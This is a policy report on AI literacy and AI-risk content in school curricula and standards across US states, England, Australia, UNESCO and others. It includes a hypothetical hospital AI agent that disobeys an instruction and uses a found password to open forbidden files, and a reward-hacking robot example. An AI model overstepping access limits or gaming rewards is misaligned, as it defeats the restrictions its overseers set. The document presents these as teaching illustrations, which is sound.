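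Schools can also lack a suitable course when the subject is a graduation requirement. North Carolina requires computer science for graduation, but the North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) lets public schools in two counties obtain a waiver for pupils who entered ninth grade in 2026. The schools must notify the state that they have no suitable course, and by 1 January 2027 they must name the approved course they will offer from the next school year. One of the counties is Wake, which contains the state capital, so the shortage isn't limited to remote rural districts.

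### What the federal government has done

In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to promote AI literacy and the use of AI in classrooms. The US Department of Education also made AI in education a priority for its grants, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026).

FutureEd mentions no risks in its short account of the federal measures, but it lists bias, misinformation and overreliance as concerns that the states are responding to. The federal measures encourage AI education without setting what pupils must learn, so a district could follow them by buying a tutoring app without teaching pupils why it makes mistakes.

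The federal government has indirectly supported more detailed content on AI risk through the National Science Foundation, which helped fund the new computer science standards from the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA). The standards cover bias, privacy and harmful AI output, but they carry a notice that they don't necessarily reflect the foundation's views, and no state has to adopt them.

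Some states also restrict federal and national involvement. Utah's law on its digital teaching grants, for example, rules out any federal requirement or national programme unless the state approves it separately.

### Utah and Alabama: AI in required courses

By 10 June 2026, FutureEd was following 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching in 27 states, and 11 had become law. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, counted more, with 134 bills in 31 states, probably because it included more bills on matters such as data privacy. Neither total is a good guide to how many pupils will learn about AI. Of the seven new laws FutureEd describes, only three, two in Utah and one in Alabama, are mainly about what pupils study.

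Utah's content on AI risk is clearer. The Utah Legislature's *Digital Skills Amendments* (2026) sets the topics for a digital skills course in grade 7 or 8, when pupils are about 12 to 14. One topic is AI literacy, which includes understanding AI's "capabilities, limitations, ethical considerations, and societal implications". "Limitations" covers false answers and other failures. The other terms could include AI harms, but the list doesn't name any.

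Other topics on the list fill some of the gaps. Pupils should learn to identify misinformation and media manipulation, which could include deepfakes, and to recognise the symptoms of addictive media use, which a teacher could extend to chatbots. They should also learn how algorithms affect the information they see. But the list has 16 topics, including online etiquette, copyright and television, so AI itself might get only a lesson or two.

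The act is less clear on whether every pupil must take the course. Its summary calls the course "required", but the binding text refers only to a course that a district "offers". The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, says that districts must offer it. The News Literacy Project's *Utah’s digital skills course gets an update for the AI age* (2026) says that all middle schoolers take it. Most likely, the course was already compulsory and the legislature changed only its content.

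Utah had not previously set a state curriculum for the course. The state board must have standards in place by the 2027–28 school year, which could include a specific exercise on "limitations" or only mention the word. The legislature provided no money for the change. Utah's second law adds AI to the state's computer science standards and calls for digital literacy standards that cover ethical AI use.

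Alabama is stricter about who must study the subject but vaguer about risk. The Alabama Legislature's *HB329* (2026) requires pupils, starting with the class of 2032 (now in grade 7), to earn a credit in computer science or complete another approved course that includes it. The act defines computer science to include "emerging technologies, including, but not limited to, artificial intelligence".

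The definition touches on risk only in a reference to the "impact on society" of computers and algorithms. It doesn't mention bias, privacy or false answers. It also says courses should focus on teaching students to create new technologies, "not simply how to use technology". This could improve programming lessons, but most of these pupils will spend far more of their lives judging AI systems that other people built than creating new technologies.

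The alternative route makes the content harder to predict, because a pupil might meet the requirement through a business or engineering course that includes some computing. The education department has to write minimum standards for such courses. In July 2026 the state superintendent told districts that guidance on approved coursework would follow (Mackey (2026), in *Guidance Regarding Implementation of Act #2026-507 Computer Science Provisions*). An Alabama pupil will have to study some computer science, but whether it includes anything on AI risk depends largely on documents the department had not yet published.

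Several other states considered similar requirements in their 2026 sessions. Bills in Iowa, Illinois and Missouri would add AI to a computer science requirement for graduation. Most such bills would let the course count towards an existing requirement, which makes them easier to pass but means that pupils may take it in place of another course. Hawaii considered a six-week AI literacy course, covering ethics and generative AI, for all pupils in their last two years of high school. Because the course would be only about AI, schools would find it harder to neglect the subject than if it were one of several computing topics.

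### California and Idaho: unfinished requirements

California's 2024 law on AI literacy requires the Instructional Quality Commission only to consider adding AI literacy content to three curriculum frameworks, according to the summary in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 2876*, a database entry on the law. The commission, which recommends frameworks to the state board, could comply by considering the content and deciding against it. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) described a stronger requirement, announcing that the law directs the commission "to incorporate AI literacy content" into the frameworks.

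The three frameworks cover mathematics, science, and history and social science. The duty applies when the commission next revises each one after 1 January 2025. These subjects are good places for risk content because nearly every pupil takes them, unlike computer science. The law's definition of AI literacy includes AI's "limitations, implications" and the ethics of using it. A science teacher could have a class test an image recogniser on unusual photographs, and a history teacher could compare AI-generated propaganda with older kinds.

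The California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2876* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says the commission would have to "ensure" that new teaching materials include media literacy, but only "consider" adding AI literacy to the frameworks. The weaker verb for AI literacy seems deliberate. Even a revised framework would be advice on how to teach the subject, so some teachers could still leave AI out.

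Idaho has gone further towards requiring risk content, but it has not finished. A 2026 law requires the state's education department to write a framework for how schools deal with AI and a separate set of standards for what pupils learn about it.

The state board approved the framework in August 2026, and it now needs the legislature's approval (Idaho Education News, *State Board roundup*, 2026). The state superintendent, Debbie Critchfield, said that people had widely misunderstood the law as an order to use AI in classrooms. The same report's headline, which said the board had approved "AI standards", probably added to the confusion.

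The standards for pupils are a separate document. The Idaho Statutes' *Standards, assessments, and professional development* requires them to cover what generative AI is, how it works and how to use it "ethically, securely, and transparently". This wording mostly concerns the pupil's own conduct. A pupil could learn to use a chatbot ethically, for example by acknowledging its help with an essay, without learning that its answers may be false.

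The first draft seems broader. Idaho Education News' *Idaho’s AI draft standards aim to teach students when — and how* reports that it would also teach pupils to think critically about AI's output. The draft was still under review in late August, according to the Idaho Education Association's *How Should Students Use AI in Schools?* (2026). The law covers pupils from kindergarten to grade 12, but its description of the standards does not assign them to a course. Idaho, like Finland, therefore still has to make somebody responsible for teaching them.

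### Ohio and other states that require policies

The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required every school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The state's model policy must address the appropriate use of AI by pupils and staff. *Ohio Mandates AI Policy in K-12*, by the training provider AI for Education, notes that the mandate doesn't require districts to teach AI literacy. The law therefore specifies no content on AI risk, no subject in which to teach it and no required course.

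A proposed Ohio law, H.B. 594, would require pupils who start ninth grade on or after 1 July 2029 to complete a unit of computer science with AI content. This would make Ohio's requirements more like Alabama's.

Oklahoma also requires district policies, and its rules are more specific. Schools may not use AI as the main basis for grades, discipline or other high-stakes decisions, and parents can opt their children out of AI tools. These rules could protect pupils from AI harms. They would also make good material for a lesson on why a school shouldn't let software decide whom to punish, but they don't require schools to teach one.

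Virginia's new law funds pilots and requires guidance and district policies, while Maryland's combines guidance and policies with AI literacy in preparation for college and careers. *Inside the Race to Legislate AI in Education* (2026), by the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, finds that rules on how schools manage AI have become the main subject of state bills, ahead of AI literacy.

South Carolina has had bills of both kinds. One, from the 2026 session, would authorise age-appropriate teaching about AI across the state and have the education agency issue guidance. It would allow lessons to cover AI risk but not require them to. Another would require parents' written consent for AI tools and ban AI from replacing teachers in core lessons, but it would not add any teaching about AI.

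Teachers there didn't wait for either bill. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (The Star, 2026) reports that educators in Charleston filled a high school auditorium in August 2026 to discuss bringing AI into their classrooms. It also reports that for many schools, AI literacy means helping children see the flaws in chatbots. Pupils can therefore get a good lesson on AI's limits in a state with no requirement, and Alabama's requirement could be met with a course that hardly covers them.

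### The Computer Science Teachers Association's standards

CSTA's standards are voluntary, but states use them when they write their own. According to CSTA (2026), seven states had computer science standards when it published the previous version of its standards in 2017, and 46 have them now. The new version came out in summer 2026.

Some states have copied the older text word for word. It mentioned AI in two statements, which CodeHS, a company that sells coding lessons, lists on its website. In the first, pupils are expected to "describe how artificial intelligence drives many software and physical systems". In the second, they are expected to program an AI algorithm that plays a game or solves a problem. The California Department of Education's *9-12S.AP.10 (Computer Science)* repeats the first statement as part of the state's optional high school standards.

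Neither statement is about risk. The 2017 version did cover bias and privacy, but for technology in general. This table compares some of the 2017 statements, listed in CSTA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with the closest ones in CSTA's *AI in the Foundational Standards* (2026).

| Topic | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | Middle school: discuss bias in existing technologies | Middle school: reduce a model's bias by improving its training data |
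| **Privacy** | Grades 9–10: explain privacy concerns about automated data collection | High school: evaluate training data for privacy implications |
| **Wrong or harmful output** | No statement on AI | High school: evaluate AI output for "bias, accuracy, and potential harms" |
| **When to use AI** | No statement on AI | Middle school: judge when AI is appropriate, given its limitations and environmental impacts |
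| **Responsibility** | Grades 11–12: evaluate how to reduce a program's harm to society | High school: evaluate the risks of people's choices in designing, deploying and regulating technology |

The biggest improvement is that pupils now learn about the cause of bias in machine learning as well as the bias itself. In grade 2, at age seven or eight, they look at how data trains a model and learn that some ways of collecting data give biased results. In grade 3 they add new data to a model's training set and see what changes. They train a model themselves in grade 5, and try to make a model less biased in middle school. Children would therefore learn about biased data two or three years earlier than in Hong Kong's trial topics, and at least three years before pupils learn about bias under England's draft.

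CSTA spread AI across all five areas of its standards because AI technologies depend on the rest of computer science. This resembles Finland's approach but keeps the content within one subject. A teacher who covers the whole course should come across AI several times, but a school that teaches only the programming part would miss most of the risk content.

In the new version, CSTA labels a statement as AI-related if its content is "foundational to AI literacy", even if it doesn't mention AI. Under one labelled statement, kindergarten children identify everyday technologies that have changed over time, which they could do in a lesson on telephones. A state that reported how many labelled statements it had adopted would probably overstate how much its pupils learn about AI.

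CSTA's explanation of errors is also incomplete. CSTA wants pupils to recognise mistakes as "predictable consequences of gaps in training data". This explains the errors of a face recogniser trained on too few dark-skinned faces, but it works less well for a chatbot, which can give a false answer even when its training data contains the correct one. A pupil who learned only this explanation might expect a chatbot with enough data to stop giving false answers.

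The standards also barely cover the harms closest to a teenager's social life. None of the main statements mentions deepfakes or chatbots that act as friends, both of which England's health guidance covers. Teachers could include these topics under headings such as harmful impacts of algorithms, but a state that teaches AI risk only through computer science will probably cover bias better than it covers either of them.

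Some of the more demanding content is in optional high school courses, which only pupils who continue after the basic course would take. In the AI course, pupils plan safeguards that keep people involved in important decisions. The example is a medical system that recommends a diagnosis but leaves the final decision to a doctor. In the cybersecurity course, they study how the same AI techniques can help attackers and defenders.

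Schools also need enough lessons to teach the basic content. CSTA assumes children get about 20 to 40 hours of computer science a year in elementary school, then the equivalent of a yearlong course in middle school and another in high school. Schools that offer less will have to leave something out, and discussions of social impact may be easier to drop than programming.

States can also add AI to their standards before CSTA does. The Colorado Department of Education's *Colorado Academic Standards* (2024) has a separate AI strand in computer science, with standards for third grade, middle school and high school. Third-graders are expected to describe how people use AI services in daily life and identify changes that AI has brought to parts of society. Both expectations closely match the wording of guidelines from AI4K12, a working group that CSTA and an association of AI researchers launched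 in 2018. Neither is clearly about risk, since a child could meet both with examples of AI being helpful.

The new CSTA text may take years to replace the old one in state standards, because states revise on their own schedules. California's standards will keep the 2017 sentence on AI until the state revises them.

### The restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of AI. New York City announced a one-year "pause" on its use by pupils through eighth grade, which covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its pupils (Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' school laptops and tablets (Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

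The New York City and Los Angeles moratoriums restrict the use of AI, but neither bans lessons about it. According to *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026), New York lets high school pupils make limited use of AI for topics such as "AI literacy", and both districts continue to pursue AI literacy. A seventh-grade teacher in either city can still hand out a printed chatbot answer and have the class find the mistakes.

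The restrictions do rule out some activities. Three of CSTA's middle school statements show how this might work in New York, if its teachers used the new standards:

- **Use an AI tool to help solve a computing problem.** Pupils probably couldn't do this themselves at school during the pause.
- **Judge when AI is appropriate.** A class could do this with paper examples, such as whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question.
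- **Improve a machine learning model by changing its training data.** This might still be possible, because the rules make exceptions for coding and robotics. But it was unclear just before term which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

The second activity is the most directly about risk and the easiest to teach without AI. The ban could even help start the discussion, since pupils may want to know why the city thinks they shouldn't use chatbots. But a head teacher who reads the policy quickly might conclude that it is safer to avoid the subject.

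Pupils in both cities will still need the lessons, as Ross points out, because a district can't control what they do on their own phones. A 13-year-old who is barred from using a chatbot at school may ask one for advice that evening, and the block on the school laptop won't help them judge the answer.

The restrictions may not last long either. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month, but by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by that August. It would make little sense to rewrite a curriculum each time the rules on use changed.

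Two new Utah laws limit screen time and require teaching in AI literacy, according to KSL's *Utah's 'tip of the spear' strategy*. By contrast, an Ohio district could write a policy that lets pupils use chatbots every day without teaching them why the answers can be wrong.

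## Whether official texts mention severe AI risk

Many of the official texts described so far cover false chatbot answers, biased data or deepfakes, but severe AI risk is much harder to find in them. A search for five topics in four documents from England, Australia and UNESCO found only one of the topics mentioned by name. The Australian page presents that topic as a future stage of the technology and doesn't connect it to any danger.

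### What the search covered

The five topics were:

- **Autonomous weapons:** weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision.
- **AI-aided attacks:** the use of AI to break into computer systems or to make biological weapons.
- **Acting against instructions:** an AI system does something that its users or makers told it not to do.
- **Loss of human control:** people can't correct or stop an AI system.
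- **AI more capable than people.**

These were the documents:

- **England's computing curriculum:** the full text that the Department for Education published in September 2013.
- **England's GCSE content:** the full text of *GCSE subject content for computer science*, in the version of March 2025. It sets out what every exam board's course must include.
- **Australia's page on AI:** the Australian Curriculum page, from its introduction to its overview of the cross-curriculum priorities. The page is a guide to existing content and adds no duties of its own.
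- **UNESCO's list:** the 222 learning outcomes from its 2022 report on government AI curricula, as reprinted by Mahon, Mac Namee and Becker, in *Mapping Upper Secondary Computer Science Specifications Against UNESCO’s Framework of AI Learning*.

A reader can repeat the check by searching for "artificial", "AI", "weapon", "attack", "cyber", "biolog", "autonom", "instruct", "control", "agency", "general" and "super". The reader also needs to check the sentence around each match, because several matches are misleading. "Biolog" matches a UNESCO outcome on using AI to generate material for subjects such as music, art and biology. A search of the Australian page for "safety" finds the principle of "safety by design", which the page explains as a way to create "more positive, civil and rewarding online experiences", not as a way to keep AI systems under control.

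In the table, "named" means the text mentions the topic in connection with AI. "Implied" means the text either covers the same danger without mentioning AI or raises the same question about AI without mentioning the danger.

| | England, computing | England, GCSE | Australia, AI page | UNESCO list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **AI-aided attacks** | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
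| **Acting against instructions** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Loss of human control** | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| **AI more capable than people** | Absent | Absent | Named: "super or super intelligent AI" | Implied |

The "implied" entries for AI-aided attacks all come from ordinary cybersecurity content. GCSE students learn about forms of attack, how to identify vulnerabilities and how to protect software. A teacher could briefly add that AI can help an attacker find vulnerabilities, but the GCSE text doesn't require this. UNESCO's list includes "an awareness of cybersecurity", and the Australian page only links to cybersecurity resources for teachers. None of the four documents mentions biological weapons.

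The Australian entry on human control is also weaker evidence of concern about severe AI risk than its wording suggests. The page says students should think about the "limits to individual human agency in an AI world", but the surrounding passage is about websites and apps that steer people's choices without their knowledge, and about algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. The concern is that people lose control over their own decisions, not that nobody can stop the system.

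No document covers AI systems that act against instructions. England's youngest pupils learn that programs follow precise instructions, but people usually instruct chatbots in everyday language, which is often ambiguous, and a chatbot may not do what it is told.

### The Australian page on stages of AI

The Australian Curriculum page says that academics divide AI into three stages: narrow AI, general AI, and "super or super intelligent AI". It adds, "Experts place current development in the narrow AI stage." The text doesn't define the stages but refers readers to an infographic. In common usage, narrow AI handles a limited kind of task, general AI matches people across most tasks, and superintelligent AI exceeds them.

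The page is undated, but it cites web pages that its writers consulted in September 2023 and April 2024, and the web addresses of its infographics suggest that they date from August 2019. An older copy of the Australian Curriculum page has the same passage. The sentence about "current development" is therefore probably at least two years old, and the idea behind it may be older. A pupil who reads it in December 2026 can't tell how old the claim is, because the page doesn't name the experts or give the year of their judgement.

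A pupil would learn from this passage that people have thought about AI more capable than themselves and that it doesn't exist yet, but not why anyone might worry about it. The concerns that follow on the page are fake and misleading content, how to tell fact from error, the effect on jobs, and AI as a co-worker. The large effects the page describes elsewhere are economic and environmental. It says that AI might automate "perhaps half" of certain kinds of work and that it uses up natural resources.

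The word "narrow" described spam filters and chess programs well, but it fits current systems poorly because a single model can write software, translate a letter and solve a difficult mathematics problem. Experts can disagree about whether such a model counts as general AI, but a pupil who hears it described only as "narrow" may underestimate what it can do.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to tidy up its appointment records. The staff tell it not to open another department's files. The agent can't finish the job without those files, so it uses a password it finds in an old document to open them.

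A pupil who thinks of AI as something like a spam filter would probably not expect this. The three stages don't help much either, because they make it easy to assume that an AI system will get around people's restrictions only once it is cleverer than they are, though the agent in the example needed only ordinary office skills.

The same page has better material for a lesson on this incident, an OECD definition under which AI systems differ in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". A class could use it to compare the spam filter with the hospital's agent and ask which needs closer supervision. The page offers the definition as background for teachers and doesn't suggest such a lesson.

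### The UNESCO outcome that humans control AI

One outcome on UNESCO's 2022 list is that a pupil "understands that humans control AI and machine learning". UNESCO drew the list from curricula that governments had approved or were about to approve, so the outcome reflects what some curriculum writers thought before most pupils had used a chatbot.

The sentence could teach a pupil at least three different things:

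- **People make AI.** They choose the data, build the system and decide where to use it.
- **People are responsible for AI.** A company can't excuse a harmful decision by blaming its software.
- **People can always stop AI.** Whatever a system does, somebody can correct it or switch it off.

UNESCO lists the outcome under both "human agency" and "personal responsibility", so it probably had the first two meanings in mind. But the wording also allows the third, and a child could easily read it that way.

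The first two meanings fit the hospital example well. People built the agent and gave it the task, and the hospital is still responsible for its patients' records. The third fits less well. The staff could presumably switch the agent off once they noticed, but it had already disobeyed a clear instruction. A pupil who had learned that humans control AI might conclude that somebody at the hospital had told the agent to use the password.

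Mahon and colleagues looked for UNESCO's outcomes in computing courses for 16- to 18-year-olds in seven places, including England, Ireland and Western Australia. They mark this outcome as missing from four of the seven courses when it is listed as knowledge, but from none when it is listed as a value in almost the same words. They also counted implicit coverage, so a course might suggest the attitude without teaching the fact, or they may have been inconsistent. Either way, deciding what a text implies takes a lot of judgement, including for the table above.

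UNESCO's list also includes "the concepts and challenges of artificial general intelligence", which Mahon and colleagues found missing from six of the seven courses. This is the closest the list comes to mentioning AI more capable than people. The "challenges" could be dangers, but could just as well be the technical difficulties of building such a system.

UNESCO's 2024 framework for students is more careful about control. According to Miao, students should still understand that AI is "human-led", but they should also be aware of human control "at regulation and institutional levels" and think critically about the "dynamic relationship between human agency and machine agency". Pupils could apply this to the hospital by asking who approved the agent, what the law required and who was supposed to be watching it. The word "dynamic" also suggests that the balance between people and machines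 can change, which the 2022 outcome does not.

### The other countries

For South Korea, Singapore, Finland, China, India and the US states, the evidence consists mainly of summaries, topic headings and individual clauses. These can show that a topic is present, but they are a poor basis for calling it absent, because a summary can easily leave out one line of a long document. They do give some indication of where severe risk might appear:

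- **South Korea:** the "AI ethics" in the 2022 curriculum could extend to autonomous weapons, as in Han's example of killer robots.
- **Singapore:** the outlines of the coding courses go no further than over-reliance on technology.
- **Finland:** if AI is not in the core curriculum, as Hannula reports, the text can't name any of the five topics as an AI risk, though its general aim on the risks of technology leaves room for them.
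- **China:** the summary of the national guide mentions national security, but not weapons or loss of control.
- **India:** the two units on risk in the new module don't appear to cover any of the five topics.
- **US states:** the AI clauses quoted earlier from the laws of Utah, Alabama and Idaho are too general to name any of the five. The detailed standards could be more specific.

The heading "reinforcement learning" in Beijing's course structure, which Miao lists for grades 10 to 12, could lead to the topic of AI acting against people's wishes. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If pupils reward a simulated robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, it may learn to drop the same piece and pick it up again. The robot does exactly what earns the reward, so this isn't quite disobedience, but it shows how a system can fail to do what people wanted.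 It is unclear from the heading whether teachers are meant to discuss this.

The clearest mention of severe AI risk outside the table is in the Computer Science Teachers Association's voluntary American standards. Their optional cybersecurity course includes attackers' use of AI, which counts as naming AI-aided cyberattacks, but few pupils are likely to take it.

### The reasons officials have given

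In a parliamentary answer copied by Parallel Parliament, the government said that AI itself "is not explicitly labelled" in England's computing curriculum because the curriculum is meant to allow study of "the full breadth of computing fields". It added that programming, which runs through the curriculum, is the "bedrock" of AI. The answer probably dates from about 2018, since it describes the National Centre for Computing Education as still to be created.

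This is a reasonable explanation for not listing every branch of computing, but a weaker one for leaving out AI risk, because a pupil can study programming for years without learning that an AI system might not follow an instruction.

The current education secretary, Lucy Powell, gives a different reason in the Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026), saying that what schools teach "has not kept pace with the world" in which children are growing up. In the same announcement, the department promises to slim down an "overloaded" curriculum, which suggests that any new topic has to compete for space.

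None of these statements is about severe AI risk. Any explanation for that particular gap is therefore an inference.

### Other likely reasons

The age of the texts and their slow revision probably explain much of the lack of attention to severe AI risk. England's last national curriculum review before the recent one was in the early 2010s, according to the House of Commons Library. Schools will have used the resulting computing text for 14 years when its replacement arrives in 2028. Finland's core curriculum will be about 13 years old if the planned revision appears in 2027, and the American computing standards went nine years between versions. An estimate of five to ten years between revisions is therefore too short for some of these documents.

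Guidance can change faster. England's guidance on relationships and health already covers chatbots, and Oak National Academy, which provides lessons for schools, says its materials help pupils understand chatbots' limitations. But according to Tes' *New RSHE guidance* (2025), the government proposed to review the guidance every six years instead of every three. If the six years run from the 2025 text, the next review would be due in 2031.

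The age of the documents can't be the whole explanation, though. The government updated the GCSE content in March 2025 without adding AI, although this may have been only a minor edit. The Department for Education's summary of the new draft is stronger evidence because it mentions none of the five topics, but the draft is much longer and could include some of them.

Pupils' age is a plausible reason for leaving autonomous weapons out of lessons for seven-year-olds, but a less convincing one for students of 15 or 16. Ministries also do not avoid all large-scale dangers, since the Department for Education plans to include climate change in citizenship.

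**Expert disagreement** may matter more. Drafters might not want to commit schools for a decade to a claim about superintelligent AI that researchers dispute. This would help explain why the "implied" entries are strongest for cyberattacks, a familiar danger that computing teachers already cover. But the Australian page presents one expert view of the stages of AI as settled, so disagreement doesn't seem to have deterred its writers.

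## Studies that code several curricula against one list

The search of four documents for five topics was a small coding study. Larger studies check more curricula against longer lists of up to 222 outcomes.

Studies that code several curricula against one list suggest that AI courses usually include something on ethics but often leave out specific harms. The results depend heavily on which subjects the researchers read and how much a text must contain before they count an outcome as present.

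### UNESCO's survey of 2022

UNESCO's *K-12 AI curricula* (2022) looked for AI curricula that governments had endorsed. The agency sent a questionnaire to its 193 member states and a similar one to more than 10,000 companies and other organisations. Fifty-one member states replied, and 29 countries and one territory completed the full survey. UNESCO then dropped curricula that had no outcomes specific to AI, covered only vocational schools, lacked national or regional approval, or came with too little information.

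This left 14 endorsed curricula in 11 countries: Armenia, Austria, Belgium, China, India, Kuwait, Portugal, Qatar, Serbia, South Korea and the UAE. Qatar, Serbia and South Korea had two each. Five governments were developing another seven curricula, three of them in Serbia.

A country's absence from this list doesn't show that its schools taught nothing about AI. Singapore's representative reported no AI curriculum, and UNESCO doesn't name Finland, Australia or the UK among the countries that reported having one or among those that reported having none. The selection also wasn't fully systematic. China and India are among the 11 but not among the countries whose representatives reported a curriculum, so UNESCO presumably found theirs another way.

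On average, courses in the survey spent 41% of their time on the foundations of AI, such as programming and data literacy, and 25% on understanding, using and developing AI. They spent 24% on ethics and social impact, and the remaining 10% was unspecified. This table divides the 24% among its three topics.

| Topic | Average share of course time | Curricula that cover it (of 21) | Median hours where covered |
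|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications of AI to other fields** | 12% | 18 | 5.2 |
| **Ethics of AI** | 7% | 17 | 6 |
| **Social implications of AI** | 5% | 12 | 7.3 |

Half of the 24% is therefore for applications in fields such as art, music and health, and a lesson on how musicians use AI need not mention any risk. Without the applications, the average falls to 12%, which is a better guide to the risk share but still a rough one. It includes some of AI's benefits, and it may leave out some teaching about AI's limits, which pupils might learn under data literacy, a topic UNESCO counts as foundations.

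The curricula varied widely around these averages. The share of time for ethics and social impact ranged from zero in Armenia's course to 60% in Serbia's Informatics and Programming and Jordan's Digital Skills, though that was only two hours in each of the two courses. Qatar's advanced computing track spent 12 hours on the category, which was less than 5% of its time. Kuwait's curriculum spent the most hours on it, at 185.

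Shares and hours can rank courses in opposite orders. The shares for the Serbian and Qatari courses average about 31%, but together the courses spend only 14 of roughly 603 hours on the category, or about 2%. UNESCO's 24% is an average of shares, so a very short course counts as much as a very long one. Of the total hours that UNESCO could assign to a category, about 18% went to ethics and social impact, and about 11% went to ethics and social implications alone.

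The underlying figures are also fairly rough. Those for government curricula are mostly officials' estimates. The averages cover 21 curricula, so they must include some that governments had not endorsed. The chart of individual courses includes drafts as well as courses from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One passage gives ethics and social impact 35% of the Austrian course, or 50 of its 144 hours, while another puts the share below 10%.

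The survey's other main product is its list of 222 learning outcomes. UNESCO compiled it from all the curricula together and did not score countries separately, so the list shows that at least one course included an outcome but not which course. It does show the level of schooling. Understanding how AI can benefit people appears in primary, middle and high school, while describing AI's limitations appears at only one level.

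### Seven computing courses against the list

In 2024, Mahon and colleagues scored seven computing courses against the list, one each from England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland, Ireland, Malta and Western Australia. One researcher rated every outcome on a four-point scale: not addressed, partially addressed, interwoven into content, or addressed in content. A second reviewed the ratings, and all three researchers discussed the disagreements.

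The published tables show only which outcomes a course did not address at all. These are some of the results for knowledge of ethics and social impact:

| Outcome | Courses that lack it (of 7) |
|---|---|
| **Social consequences of deepfakes** | 7 |
| **Cases where AI has been clearly fair or unfair** | 7 |
| **Algorithmic bias and its sources** | 6 |
| **Ways to reduce algorithmic bias** | 6 |
| **How misinformation spreads** | 5 |
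| **The limitations of AI** | 4 |
| **Ethical considerations and dilemmas** | 2 |
| **How AI is changing jobs** | 0 |

Most of the courses cover ethics in general but not the particular harms, partly because one phrase about ethical dilemmas may be enough to meet a broad outcome.

The gaps are larger for skills. Eight of the ten skills under the ethics of AI appear in none of the seven courses, including identifying bias in an algorithm and seeking redress when one's rights are violated.

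Northern Ireland's Digital Technology course covered more of the AI outcomes than the other six. Its specification dates from 2019, so a course could include a fair amount on AI even before ChatGPT.

Mahon and colleagues conclude that values and attitudes are under-represented in all the regions, especially social and societal values, but their tables only weakly support this. They compare seven courses against 31 values outcomes and mark only 33 of the 217 combinations (15%) as missing. The share missing is 29% in the social and societal sections, compared with 85% for skills in ethics and social impact. The courses may cover many of the values only partially, which would support the conclusion, but the tables don't include scores for partial coverage.

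Some of the gaps may not matter much. UNESCO's list covers all of schooling, while Mahon and colleagues coded only the last two years. None of the seven courses includes making simple charts with a spreadsheet, presumably because students learned it when they were younger. All seven also omit "the six key features of misinformation", but that set comes from MIT's course, and a teacher could cover misinformation well without using it.

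The courses also reach few students. In 2023, 659 students took the A-level exam in Wales, and 596 completed the subject in Northern Ireland.

### How one outcome can change a score

One outcome on the list is that a pupil "understands methods of mitigating/lessening bias in AI algorithms". Suppose a course requires students to check whether a dataset is accurate and complete, but mentions neither bias nor AI. Such checks can reduce bias in an AI system that learns from the data, so one researcher could reasonably score the outcome as "partially addressed" and another as "not addressed". If students also have to consider fairness in each project, a third might score it as "interwoven".

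These differences matter more when researchers reduce the scale to yes or no. The second and third researchers would record the outcome as present if any coverage counts, but all three would record it as absent if only explicit coverage counts.

The real scores for this outcome differ just as much. UNESCO lists it twice, once as knowledge and once as an example of integrity, which is a value. Mahon and colleagues found it in only one of the seven courses as knowledge, but in all seven as a value. As with the outcome that humans control AI, the researchers probably used a looser test for values. They also found researching exposed private data on the internet in none of the courses as a skill, but in all seven as a value.

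A country's score can change depending on which levels of coverage are counted. Suppose a list has 20 ethics outcomes, and a country's course addresses four explicitly, interweaves three, addresses five partially and leaves out eight. Its coverage is 60% if everything counts, 35% without the partial scores and 20% if only explicit content counts. A country that covers nine outcomes, all explicitly, would score 45% in each case. It would rank below the first country when everything counts and above it in the other two cases.

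Researchers can at least measure how often they disagree. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, had two people code 36 documents separately, and they agreed on 86.3% of the yes-or-no marks. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

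The two coders' kappa was 0.73, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the marks by chance. A kappa of 0.73 conventionally counts as substantial agreement, but the marks could still depend a good deal on the coders' judgement.

After the two coders had settled their differences, Memon and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for mistakes. It flagged 145 of the 1,080 marks, and the researchers changed 60 of those, or one in 18 of all the marks. Such changes matter little for a topic that nearly every document covers, but they matter more in a study of seven courses, where one changed mark moves a result by 14 percentage points.

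### What coding only computing courses leaves out

All seven computing courses omit deepfakes, but England's guidance on relationships and health covers them in some detail. A reader of only the coding tables could conclude that English schools have no reason to teach about deepfakes.

UNESCO's survey also omits relevant subjects in other countries. For South Korea, it lists two high school electives, AI Basics and AI Mathematics, but not moral education, which every younger pupil takes. It mentions that the UAE also integrated AI into social studies and moral education, but lists only the country's technology curriculum.

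A search for "AI curricula" can miss much of what Singapore offers. According to Grover and colleagues, the country has no standalone national curriculum for AI literacy, but pupils can learn about AI in other ways. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, runs sessions for secondary pupils on how AI works, its limitations and real ethical dilemmas. A free online course for 16- to 19-year-olds covers algorithmic bias and privacy. Many schools have also added AI to their science and technology projects. None of this is compulsory for every pupil, so Singapore's answer to UNESCO was accurate but incomplete.

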